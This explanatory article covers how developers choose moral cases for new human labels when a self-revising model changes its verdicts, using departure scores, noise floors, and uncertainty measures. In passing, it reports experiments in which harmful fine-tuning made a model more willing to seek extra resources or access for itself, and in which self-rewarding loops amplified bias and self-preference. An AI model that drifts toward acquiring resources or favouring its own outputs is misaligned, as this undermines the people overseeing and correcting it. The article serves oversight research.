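# Choosing which moral cases people should judge again when an AI revises its own verdicts

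## Why would a model that revises its own moral verdicts need fresh human judgments?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, answer moral questions every day, such as whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages or whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient. A model's judgment on one such case, for example "wrong" or "permissible", is a *verdict*. To train or check these verdicts, developers collect *human labels*, which are judgments people record after reading a case. Human labeling is slow and expensive, and a model can encounter far more cases than people could ever read, so developers also let models do part of the judging. A *self-revising model* is one whose next version learns partly from the current version's judgments or rankings.

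Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, already works this way. It wrote a "constitution" describing the values it wants the model to have. According to its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses that document to write training data and rank possible responses, and the company can use both to train later versions. People wrote the constitution, but in this part of the training Claude interprets how it applies to a particular case.

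The danger is *moral drift*, in which the model's verdicts move away from human judgment without good reason. A model's verdicts may also differ from people's because it accounts for something they overlooked, which would not be drift. Fresh human labels can reveal drift and help correct it, but they are scarce, so someone has to choose which cases people should judge.

### One round of the loop

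The loop starts with a *case pool*, a set of moral cases without human labels. The model answers each case, usually several times because its answers can vary. The model, or a copy of it, then acts as a judge and ranks the answers, and the preferred ones become training data. Training makes similar answers more likely and produces a new version of the model, which both writes and judges the answers in the next round.

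*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces this design to an earlier method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the standard of judgment changes along with the answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) sets out a bare form of it in mathematics. Write π_t(y|x) for the probability that version t gives answer y to case x. The reward for an answer is then

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x).

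In each round the model samples pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training shifts probability towards the answer with the higher reward.

Suppose a version answers "permissible" 70% of the time on some case and "wrong" 30% of the time. The rewards are log 0.7, about −0.36, and log 0.3, about −1.20, so "permissible" wins whenever the two are compared, and the next version will tend to give it more often. This reduces wavering if people would also call the act permissible, but reinforces an error if they would call it wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases because they depend only on the model's own probabilities. Judges in real pipelines usually apply written principles instead of raw probabilities, so they need not favour the most common answer, but the model still interprets those principles.

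Small biases can grow in such a loop. Quintin Pope's research agenda on supervising AIs that improve other AIs gives the example of a model that cleans its own training texts by deleting whatever it rates as implausible. A slight bias against some group makes it delete favourable texts about that group a little too often. The next model learns from what remains, comes out more biased, and deletes more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites experiments in which political bias grew over successive cycles, and others in which self-rewarding training increased a model's preference for its own outputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* warns that optimisation dynamics alone can make a self-training model worse, even without a bad judge.

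### How far a loop can move a value

A 2026 experiment on "value dynamics" measured this in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which have about 4 and 7 billion parameters. The experimenter first trained a known leaning into the models, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to describe their own coding habits as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. Before the next round, the experimenter measured the leaning again on separate prompts. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that took the gamble.

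Two quantities forecast the movement. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the leaning among the six candidates. *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the leaning. Their product estimates how far the kept answers will lie from the average candidate:

kept mean − candidate mean ≈ spread × agreement.

Suppose three of the six candidates take the gamble. The candidate mean and the spread are then both 0.5. A judge that always favours gambling has an agreement of 1 and keeps two gambling answers, so the kept mean is 1. The difference between the two means is 0.5, which equals the agreement times the spread. If all six candidates take the gamble, the spread is zero and the judge's preference makes no difference.

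Across 367 rounds, the product explained about 80% of the variation in the actual differences. Each new version was then fairly close to the kept mean. Using that mean as the prediction gave an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, a moderate improvement on the 0.128 from guessing no change. The improvement was larger for forecasts of whole runs. With spread and agreement held at their first-round values, the average error for a run's final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for guessing no change. The loop therefore had a strong effect, moving the leaning by an average of 0.431 over a run. The forecast error rose only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

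The experimenter also tried to change the course of the loop. In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical and the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the variety, and the judge's preferences began to affect the value again. In another run, the value had risen almost to the top of the scale, and it began to fall when the experimenter replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer. Each result comes from a single experiment, but together they suggest that a loop whose answers have converged will not correct itself using only its own output, and that material from outside can make it change again. Human labels are one possible source of such material.

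All this is indirect evidence about morals. The models had four and seven billion parameters, the runs were short, and each round of training used only a few selected answers. The experiments measured gambling and statements about code, not moral judgments. The forecasts were also weakened by shifts in agreement during the runs, because training kept changing the answers being judged. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these shifts were enough to send some up and others down.

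### Changes across released models

The best evidence on moral judgments themselves comes from comparing successive released models. These comparisons show roughly how much a model's values can shift between versions, but they cannot isolate the effect of self-judging, because developers also change their data, methods and aims between releases.

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models from six families and 1,649 people in the United States forced choices between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with few savings has had a bad day and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The model can write it, which counts as respecting autonomy, or first go through the user's finances with them. The newest model gave autonomy less weight than the oldest in every family except xAI's Grok.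 Most of the drop came in low-stakes scenarios like the resignation letter, where the oldest DeepSeek model chose autonomy in 18 of 27 consistent answers and the newest in 1 of 35. The human participants chose autonomy 54% of the time in such scenarios, so the newer models had moved away from people on this point.

Moral judgments also shift between models on other tests. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". For most developers covered, newer releases tended to keep to the rule more firmly than older ones. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models rate the wrongness of 116 short vignettes and compared their ratings with averages from a representative sample of Americans. For almost every developer, ratings from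 the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. These models treated breaches of loyalty and authority as less serious than people did, and gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty.

A rising concern for liberty need not contradict the falling weight on autonomy, because the two findings come from different questions. One of Kirgis's vignettes has a man telling his fiancée that she must switch to his political party, whereas Mitic and colleagues tested whether the model itself would defer to a user. A model can condemn the fiancé and still delay the letter of resignation. Its verdicts can therefore drift in different directions in neighbouring parts of ethics, and a single overall score may hide this.

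The largest change in verdicts on identical cases comes from outside ethics. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked successive versions of Claude Opus to review the same scientific papers. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of them on the "accept" side, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated only 12% there. Of the 22 papers that Guo could compare directly, 15 moved down and none moved up, whereas running either version a second time moved just one paper across the accept line. Human reviewers rated 31% on the accept side. By their standard, the older version was far too generous and the newer one too harsh, so a large correction in the right direction can still overshoot.

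### Why earlier human labels say less about later versions

A label that people gave before the loop began remains a sound record of what they thought about that case, but a conclusion about the model based on such labels can become outdated as the model changes. Suppose people judged 1,000 cases and the model agreed with them on 930. That 93% agreement rate describes the version that gave those verdicts, and a later version's rate may be quite different.

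The developer could run the new version on the same 1,000 cases, which is inexpensive and worth doing. But labelled cases are also the most likely to have been included in training, so a model may match those labels from memory while its verdicts on other cases change. Guo had this problem with papers whose acceptance decisions were already public. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognised, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. For the main comparison, Guo therefore used submissions whose decisions were still pending.

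Training can also change a model's verdicts on subjects far from anything in the new data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. Afterwards the model was much more willing to take options that would expand its own resources or access. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers on such questions was 30 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained only on sound advice. With reasoning switched on, the gap was about one point. Old labels on medical cases would very likely have missed this change, and even a test about resources and access could have missed it if run only with reasoning switched on.

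*The Moving Target*, an audit of four open model lines over three generations each, advises against applying one version's trust score to a later version without measuring again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) profiled 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and call the version "essential metadata" in any evaluation of values. Guo wants people to check every new version of an AI reviewer against human decisions before relying on its scores.

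### A million cases and a thousand human labels

Suppose a developer has a case pool of one million moral cases, each with a yes-or-no question about whether the act is wrong. The developer already has verdicts on all of them from an earlier version of the model, the *baseline version*, and now runs the new one. The two versions disagree on 20,000 cases, called the *changed cases*. Their share of the pool, here 2%, is the *churn*. People have time to judge about a thousand cases.

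The developer could draw a *random sample*, in which every case in the pool has the same chance of selection. A thousand cases drawn that way would include about 20 whose verdicts changed. If people instead judged a thousand changed cases, they would cover one in twenty of the changed cases and none of the 980,000 on which the versions agree.

A changed verdict may be noise rather than drift, since models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5 to 98.8% of the time when identical moral prompts were repeated two to four weeks apart. At that rate, an unchanged model would flip between 12,000 and 25,000 verdicts in a pool of a million, which could account for all 20,000 in the example. A GPT model in the same study gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after a gap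 of days, which would mean 144,000 flips. A real change could just as easily be an improvement as drift. A person has to read the case to tell which of these happened, because the two verdicts alone are not enough.

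## How are cases found on which a model departs from its earlier verdicts?

Finding candidates takes only computing time, because both versions can answer every case in the pool before any person reads one. The developer gives the baseline version and the new version the same unlabelled cases in the same words, and each version answers every case several times. A *departure score* then measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones. The developer ranks the cases by this score, removes near-duplicates of higher-ranked cases, and sends people as many of the top cases as they have time to judge.

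Suppose each version answers every case ten times. These are invented counts for three cases:

| Case | Baseline version says "wrong" | New version says "wrong" | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse lies to a dying patient | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | changes |
| Someone reads a partner's messages | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | changes |
| Someone keeps a wallet they found | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | stays "wrong" |

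The messages case is the weakest sign of change, but a developer who looked only for changed verdicts would pick it and the nurse case and pass over the wallet case. A model that is evenly split on a case and has not changed will produce two sets of ten answers at least as far apart as those in the messages case about half the time. A model with a constant 80% chance of saying "wrong" would show a gap as large as the one in the wallet case only about one time in twenty.

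### Verdicts, degrees and reasons

A flipped verdict is the simplest departure score, and it is easy to explain to the people who will read the cases. Its weakness is that flips happen mostly where the model was nearly undecided. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* shows why. For each of 20 dilemmas, models rated on numerical scales how acceptable each of two opposed courses of action was. The difference between the ratings gave a stance θ, from −1 to 1. The study then fitted a curve linking the stance to the model's yes-or-no answers. Leaving out the effects of wording, the curve is

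P(model endorses the action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s)),

where a small s means that the answer switches abruptly as the stance crosses zero. Take s = 0.1. If the stance falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of endorsement drops only from 99.97% to 95%, and the verdict almost never changes. If the stance falls from 0.05 to −0.05, a fifth of that distance, the chance drops from 62% to 38% and the majority verdict flips. Fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so the same movement in stance can produce many flips in one model and few in another.

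A graded score, such as this stance or the share of "wrong" verdicts across repeated answers, detects large shifts that have not yet changed the verdict. But the scores need room to move along the scale. Kaplan had an AI judge rate replies from 1 to 7 to try to catch partial changes that a yes-or-no label would miss. With reasoning on, 97% of the reference model's replies already scored 7, and the finer scale added little.

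A model can also keep its verdict but change its reasons. Suppose the old version condemned the nurse's lie because patients have a right to the truth, and the new one condemns it because the family might find out. The two versions agree on this case but could disagree on one where nobody would find out.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, measured how often verdicts and stated reasons change. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios, three times in "instant" mode and three times in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it answers. (For Gemini, "instant" meant minimal reasoning.) With each verdict, the model chose the ethical framework behind it from six options, such as utilitarian, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontological, which judges them by duties and rules. Madur then compared the majority answers in the two modes:

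| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

In every model the framework changed more often than the verdict, so a search for flipped verdicts would have missed many cases where the stated reasons had changed. But Madur compared two settings of each model rather than two versions. Claude also used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, which may partly explain why Claude's verdicts hardly changed.

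Framework labels are also noisy. When a model answered the same scenario three times in the same mode, its verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its framework on 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. Some of the framework changes in the table would probably have appeared without any change of mode. The labels don't always match the reasoning either. Madur searched the models' reasoning for words typical of each framework. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the framework with the most such words matched the chosen label at least 90% of the time. The match rate was 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, though only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words.

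Madur did not test whether a change of framework predicts a later change of verdict. Until someone does, it is reasonable to use a changed label to choose between cases with similar graded shifts, but the label on its own is a poor basis for selection.

Refusals need to be scored as a separate category. If the old version called an act wrong and the new one declines to answer, the model has departed from its verdict, but a program that compares only "wrong" with "permissible" may discard the case as missing data. A model can also fail to answer because it reasons for too long, so Kaplan separately counted the questions on which a model reached its token limit before answering. The original Qwen model almost never reached the limit, whereas a copy trained on correct medical advice reached it at least once on 30% of the questions.

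### Separating change from noise

The *noise floor* is the amount of apparent change when the model has not changed. A developer can measure it by comparing a version with itself. In Kaplan's *null test*, each model answered every question twice, and Kaplan treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources or access for itself, the two rates of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A 3-point difference between an old and a new version on that test would therefore be weak evidence that the model had changed.

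The floor for an average can be far lower than the floor for a single case. When moral prompts were repeated in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, GPT-5.6 Luna changed about 14% of its answers, yet its average stance on a subset of those prompts moved by only 0.001 because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. For the two Claude models, the average stance moved by at most 0.007. The two runs were about 14 days apart for most prompts and about 3 days apart for a small group. Agreement was no better after the shorter gap (83%) than after the longer one (86%), which suggests that chance, and not a gradual change in the model, caused most of the flips.

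Noise matters even more when the developer ranks a large pool, because the cases with the largest gaps due to chance rise toward the top. Suppose that the model has not changed between versions, that it is evenly split on 100,000 of the million cases in the pool, and that each version answers each case ten times. Chance alone will produce a gap of at least six answers, as large as the gap in the nurse case, on about 1.2% of those 100,000 cases. That is about 1,200 false alarms, more than the thousand cases people have time to judge.

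To reduce the number of cases that rank highly by chance, the developer can take the top 5,000, collect 50 fresh answers to each from both versions, and rank the cases again on those answers alone. A gap that arose by chance will usually shrink. Kaplan found such shrinkage for a whole topic. In a preliminary run, the rate of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 18 points after harmful training. Kaplan studied the topic further partly because of that large fall, and on newly written questions the fall was 12 points.

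Repeating one prompt doesn't show how its wording affects the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 40% of the rating prompts that models answered several times got the same answer every time. But the ratings changed when the question's form changed, for example when the scale was reversed. In the median configuration, such differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in the stance estimates, and chance differences between repeats for about 10%. Spreading ten answers over several wordings is therefore better than asking one question ten times, as long as both versions of the model get the same set of wordings.

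Yes-or-no questions have a further problem. With thinking switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. If a new version loses this habit, its answer to "Do you approve?" may change although its moral view has not. Asking both questions corrects much of the error. Write p₊ for the chance that the model backs the action by answering "yes" to "Do you approve?", and p₋ for the chance that it backs the action by answering "no" to "Do you oppose?". Then

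stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

A model that answers "no" 90% of the time to both questions has p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9, so its stance is 0. The approval question alone would have made it look firmly opposed. Alternatively, the model can answer freely, and a second model can record which side it took. Two judge models that did this for about 22,700 answers agreed on 99.3% of them and never recorded opposite sides.

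### How small a change can a test detect?

Kaplan's method can be used to work out how small a change between an old and a new model a test can detect. Both models answer the same questions, and their answers are compared question by question, so a hard question counts equally against both. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and put each question in six wordings. The smallest change that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 *standard errors*, where a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the result. In Kaplan's test, this was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

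The copy of Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful medical advice was one of a series Kaplan made to check that the test responded to changes of known strength. Each copy was trained on 6,000 medical answers, and only the harmful share varied. With reasoning off, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 5 points lower than that of a copy trained only on correct advice when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 points lower at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of it was harmful. The 5-point difference was too small to tell from noise. With reasoning on, no change was detectable until 90% of the advice was harmful, when the rate fell by 9 points.

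When three quarters of the advice was harmful, only 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. Customers may turn reasoning off to save money, so a developer needs to compare versions both with and without it. This doubles the computing cost but requires no extra human labels unless it finds more cases worth reading.

A single overall score can also hide a change. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, including self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and holding to a correct answer under pressure. Across all seven, the harmfully trained model's rate of acceptable answers was 2.6 points lower, which was within the noise, even though that average included the 18-point fall on self-interest. Overall churn can hide a change in the same way. Suppose a pool has ten topics of equal size, and chance alone changes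 2% of verdicts in each. If churn rises to 6% in end-of-life cases and stays at 2% elsewhere, the overall figure is only 2.4%. Measuring churn and its noise floor separately for each topic would reveal the tripling.

Kaplan's questions were mostly about how the model itself would behave, and the experiments used two small models, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a large model judging other people's conduct. The procedure should still work, because developers measure the noise again with their own models and questions.

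### Which earlier version should be the baseline?

A developer who compares each version of a model only with the one before it can miss a large change. Suppose the developer tracks the probability that the model calls a certain lie wrong, and sets an alarm for any change above 0.05. If each update lowers the probability by 0.02, the alarm never sounds, but after twenty updates the probability has fallen by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, for example from 0.71 to 0.31. Comparing each version with the first would have set off the alarm at the third update, when the total change reached 0.06.

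The verdict in this example flips once, at the eleventh step, when the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. A developer who compares neighbouring versions has one chance to notice the flip, and a change of 0.02 is very hard to tell from noise. By Kaplan's standard of 2.8 standard errors, detecting it on a single case would take nearly 10,000 answers from each version, while detecting the full change of 0.4 would take about 25.

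Comparing every version with the first can return the same cases to the top of the list in every round, because the differences accumulate and include improvements that people have already reviewed and accepted. One solution is to keep the first version as the baseline but replace its verdict with the human label wherever people have judged the case. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it shows what the latest round of training changed. It can also reveal a verdict that changed and then changed back, which a comparison with the first version would miss.

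Some changes come from training itself, regardless of what the training data contains. After one of Kaplan's models, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained only on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Kaplan therefore measured the effect of harmful advice against a copy trained on the same number of correct answers. The developer of a self-revising model could similarly train a control copy on the same cases, using answers written by people. Comparing the control with the revised model would show more clearly which changes came from the model's own judgments, but it would require extra training and human answers.

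The developer needs to keep a copy of whichever version serves as the baseline, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about a vet between two rounds of data collection. Stored answers help only with questions the developer has already asked. Running both versions on the same server also helps, since Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points when the same model ran on different servers.

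### From a ranking to a list for people to judge

A ranked list may contain hundreds of near-copies of one case. If a new version of the model gives more lenient verdicts on lies to patients, every story in which a nurse, doctor or hospice volunteer lies to a patient may rank high, and people could spend most of their time repeating the same judgment.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which the written rules for AI models conflict or give too little guidance. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user request that brought the two values into conflict, along with variants in which the user already favoured one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling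 a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve its computing costs, with no caveats. The process produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and an AI classifier placed every actual response on this scale. The disagreement score for scenario x and a set of models M is

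D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD(scores of the models in M on value v),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two values and SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. To reach it, at least two models must differ by 3 points or more, for example because one favours a value while the other is neutral or opposed.

The formula works equally well for two versions of one model. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so a threshold of 1.5 would pick every case on which the old and new versions differ by at least 3 points on either value.

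To remove near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues turned each scenario into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Their program then built up a selection, favouring scenarios with a high value of

disagreement score × distance to the nearest scenario already selected.

Suppose the selection already contains a case about a nurse's lie. A case about a doctor's lie has a disagreement score of 2.5 but is only 0.2 away from the nurse's case, and multiplying the two numbers gives 0.5. A case about keeping a wallet has a lower score, 1.6, but is 0.6 away, which gives 0.96, so the program adds it first. The program stopped at a threshold of 0.8, so it would not add the doctor's case. This saves people from judging nearly the same case twice, but it can leave out a case whose small difference matters morally, such as whether the patient had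 asked for the truth.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether high disagreement pointed to problems. They randomly sampled 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and examined five OpenAI models' answers. Three AI judges checked each answer against OpenAI's published rules for its models, and an answer failed if most judges found that it broke the rules or was ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five failed |
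|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement was clearly a useful guide to failures. Part of the rise from 23.9% to 82.1% is unsurprising, because when the rules allow only one of two opposed answers, at least one model must fail if they disagree. The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is more informative, because when five models answer differently, it is more likely that one of them is right. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these cases to contradictions in the rules. When a user requested risky information with a plausible research use, a model could break a safety rule by complying and a rule about assuming good intentions by refusing.

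Agreement among the models did not guarantee a good answer. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues considered a breach of OpenAI's rule on presenting any point of view. A search for changed verdicts also misses errors that both versions share.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the judges. Any two of the three agreed only 68 to 77% of the time. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's complaint was enough.

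This is indirect evidence about moral drift. Zhang and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one model, and they used AI judges to apply a company's rules, whereas a drift check would ask people for their own moral judgments. Their results make it plausible that errors are more common among cases with large departures than among random cases. They do not show how often people would reject a self-revising model's new verdict, or whether judging changed cases would reduce the number of human labels needed.

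## Are low confidence and novelty good guides to what people should judge?

Besides changed verdicts, a developer can use low confidence and novelty to choose cases for people to judge. Both signals need only the current version of the model, and they may also pick out errors that the old and new versions share. A developer who uses them expects more mistakes in cases where the model has low confidence, or where it has had little guidance because the case is unlike those people have already judged. That is often true, but a model that revises its own verdicts can become more confident without correcting its errors, and a case with new wording may not raise a new moral question.

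### Reading confidence from a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer who can see these numbers can compare the probability of "wrong" with that of "permissible". This *answer probability* is easy to read but often too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which models' probabilities were fairly accurate after initial training on text but much less accurate after training on human preferences. The reward models used in that later training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

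Asking the model how sure it is may reveal even less. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined a small model's answers to variants of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means one other person dies. In one group of variants, the model rated its confidence 8 or 9 out of 10 every time, although its verdicts differed across the variants.

A developer without access to probabilities can ask the same question many times and measure how varied the answers are. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used *normalized entropy*:

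NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model answers ten times. An even split gives an entropy of 1, nine answers against one give 0.47, and ten identical answers give 0. Nine "wrong" and one "permissible" have the same entropy as one "wrong" and nine "permissible", so a model can reverse its verdict without any change in this score.

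Two other measures take more work. The developer can reword the case several times and count how often the verdict changes. The developer can also train an *ensemble*, several copies of a model that differ in their random starting points or the order of their training data, and measure how much their probabilities vary.

### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot reduce

A model may be unsure about a case because it has seen few like it, and then human labels on similar cases should help. It may also be unsure because people disagree, as they do over assisted dying, and more labels would not resolve that disagreement. A third possible reason is that the case leaves out facts. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on philosophers' distinction between uncertainty about the facts of a situation and uncertainty about the right moral principle. If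 a story doesn't mention whether a borrower meant to return the money, someone has to add that fact before a label will settle much.

An ensemble offers a way to separate the first two kinds. Write H for entropy and p₁ to p_M for the verdict probabilities from M copies of the model. Then

total uncertainty = H(average of the pₘ),
irreducible part = average of the H(pₘ),
reducible part = total − irreducible.

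Here are two cases with invented probabilities from four copies, measured so that an even split between two verdicts counts as 1:

| Case | Probability of "wrong" | Total | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor helps a dying patient to end her life | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A carer deletes a dead client's chat history | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average probability is 0.5 in both cases. In the first, every copy gives a probability of 0.5. In the second, each copy gives one verdict a fairly high probability, but the copies disagree about which verdict. This disagreement suggests that their training did not settle the question and that a label would show which copies were right.

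Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this difference into a rule for choosing cases, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Let y be the unknown label of case x, D the labels collected so far, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BALD picks the case that maximises

H(y | x, D) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ).

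This equals how much learning the label should reduce uncertainty about θ, on average. Choosing by total entropy would treat the two cases in the table as equally useful, and Houlsby and colleagues point out that it can keep choosing cases whose labels are noisy. BALD would pick the chat history. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) includes BALD among the methods for learning a person's moral preferences from comparisons.

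BALD can go wrong in several ways. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), it was designed to choose one case and retrain the model before choosing the next, but retraining a large model takes so long that people usually label a whole batch of top-scoring cases, which may all give the model the same information. According to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), BALD selects cases that are informative about the model's parameters, without considering which cases anyone needs predictions for. An odd dispute about salvage at sea could score highly even if labeling it would do little to improve answers to the questions users ask. Self-revising models have a further problem, because if every copy learned from the same self-generated verdicts, all of them may have absorbed the same error, and the reducible part of their uncertainty will be close to zero on the cases where a label is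 needed.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, tested these ideas on Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one of 28 emotions. Their ensemble varied only the small final layer of a language model, which limited the computation needed. The irreducible part of the uncertainty tended to be larger for emotions on which people disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.49 on one set of comments and 0.34 on another, but the margin of error was wide because there were so few emotions to compare.

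Choosing cases worked less well. After 20 rounds of 500 labels each, accuracy was about 45.4% with random selection and 45.8% with selection by total entropy. The three BALD runs ended at 8%, 20% and 30%. Inoshita and Ueno attribute these poor results to BALD concentrating on rare emotions. The damage might be smaller for moral verdicts, which have fewer categories, but a pool of moral cases also has rare topics that could use up the labels. Entropy's gain of about 0.4 percentage points would hardly justify scoring the pool.

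Total uncertainty was a better guide to the model's existing mistakes than the reducible part alone. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, and 0.5 is no better than luck. It was 0.70 for total uncertainty and 0.64 for the reducible part. A developer who wants to find errors may therefore need a different score from one who wants labels for training. Some of the gap in AUROC may come from how the study defined a mistake, as a departure from the majority label, because majorities are narrow where people disagree.

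Human disagreement is worth recording in its own right. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) note that active learning, which selects the cases people label for training, usually assumes each case has a single true label. They want developers to separate reasonable disagreement from careless labelling. If people split evenly on a case and the model answers "wrong" 99% of the time, the model's certainty departs from human judgment, and a search for low-confidence answers will miss the case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests such cases are common, since language models expressed indecision far less often than people did when asked which patient should receive a scarce organ.

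### How well doubt predicts a fragile verdict

The most detailed test on moral cases is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, judged the posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote each post in ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them left it unchanged.

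Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the models' noise floor of 4 to 13%. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Verdicts flipped in 21.3% of cases when the story stayed in the first person but without the forum's slang, and in 27.3% when it moved to the third person. For nearly 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the small edits but flipped under a change in point of view, so a developer who tests stability only with minor rewording will miss these cases.

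To see whether doubt predicted these flips, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the posts 15 times. They calculated entropy from 14 answers and measured flips against the remaining one, so that the same chance variation would not affect both. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the predicted chance of a flip was 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at 0.4.

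High entropy roughly doubles the risk that a verdict will flip, but most flips may still come from low-entropy cases, which look settled. Suppose that 90 of every 100 cases have low entropy and a 20% chance of flipping, and the other 10 have high entropy and a 45% chance. On average, the low-entropy cases would produce 18 flips and the high-entropy cases between 4 and 5. A search confined to the high-entropy cases would miss about four fifths of the flips.

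The model's verdict also helped predict which cases would flip. "No one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%, compared with 8.9% for "the other party at fault". With no extra work, a developer could give priority to cases where the model blames everyone or no one.

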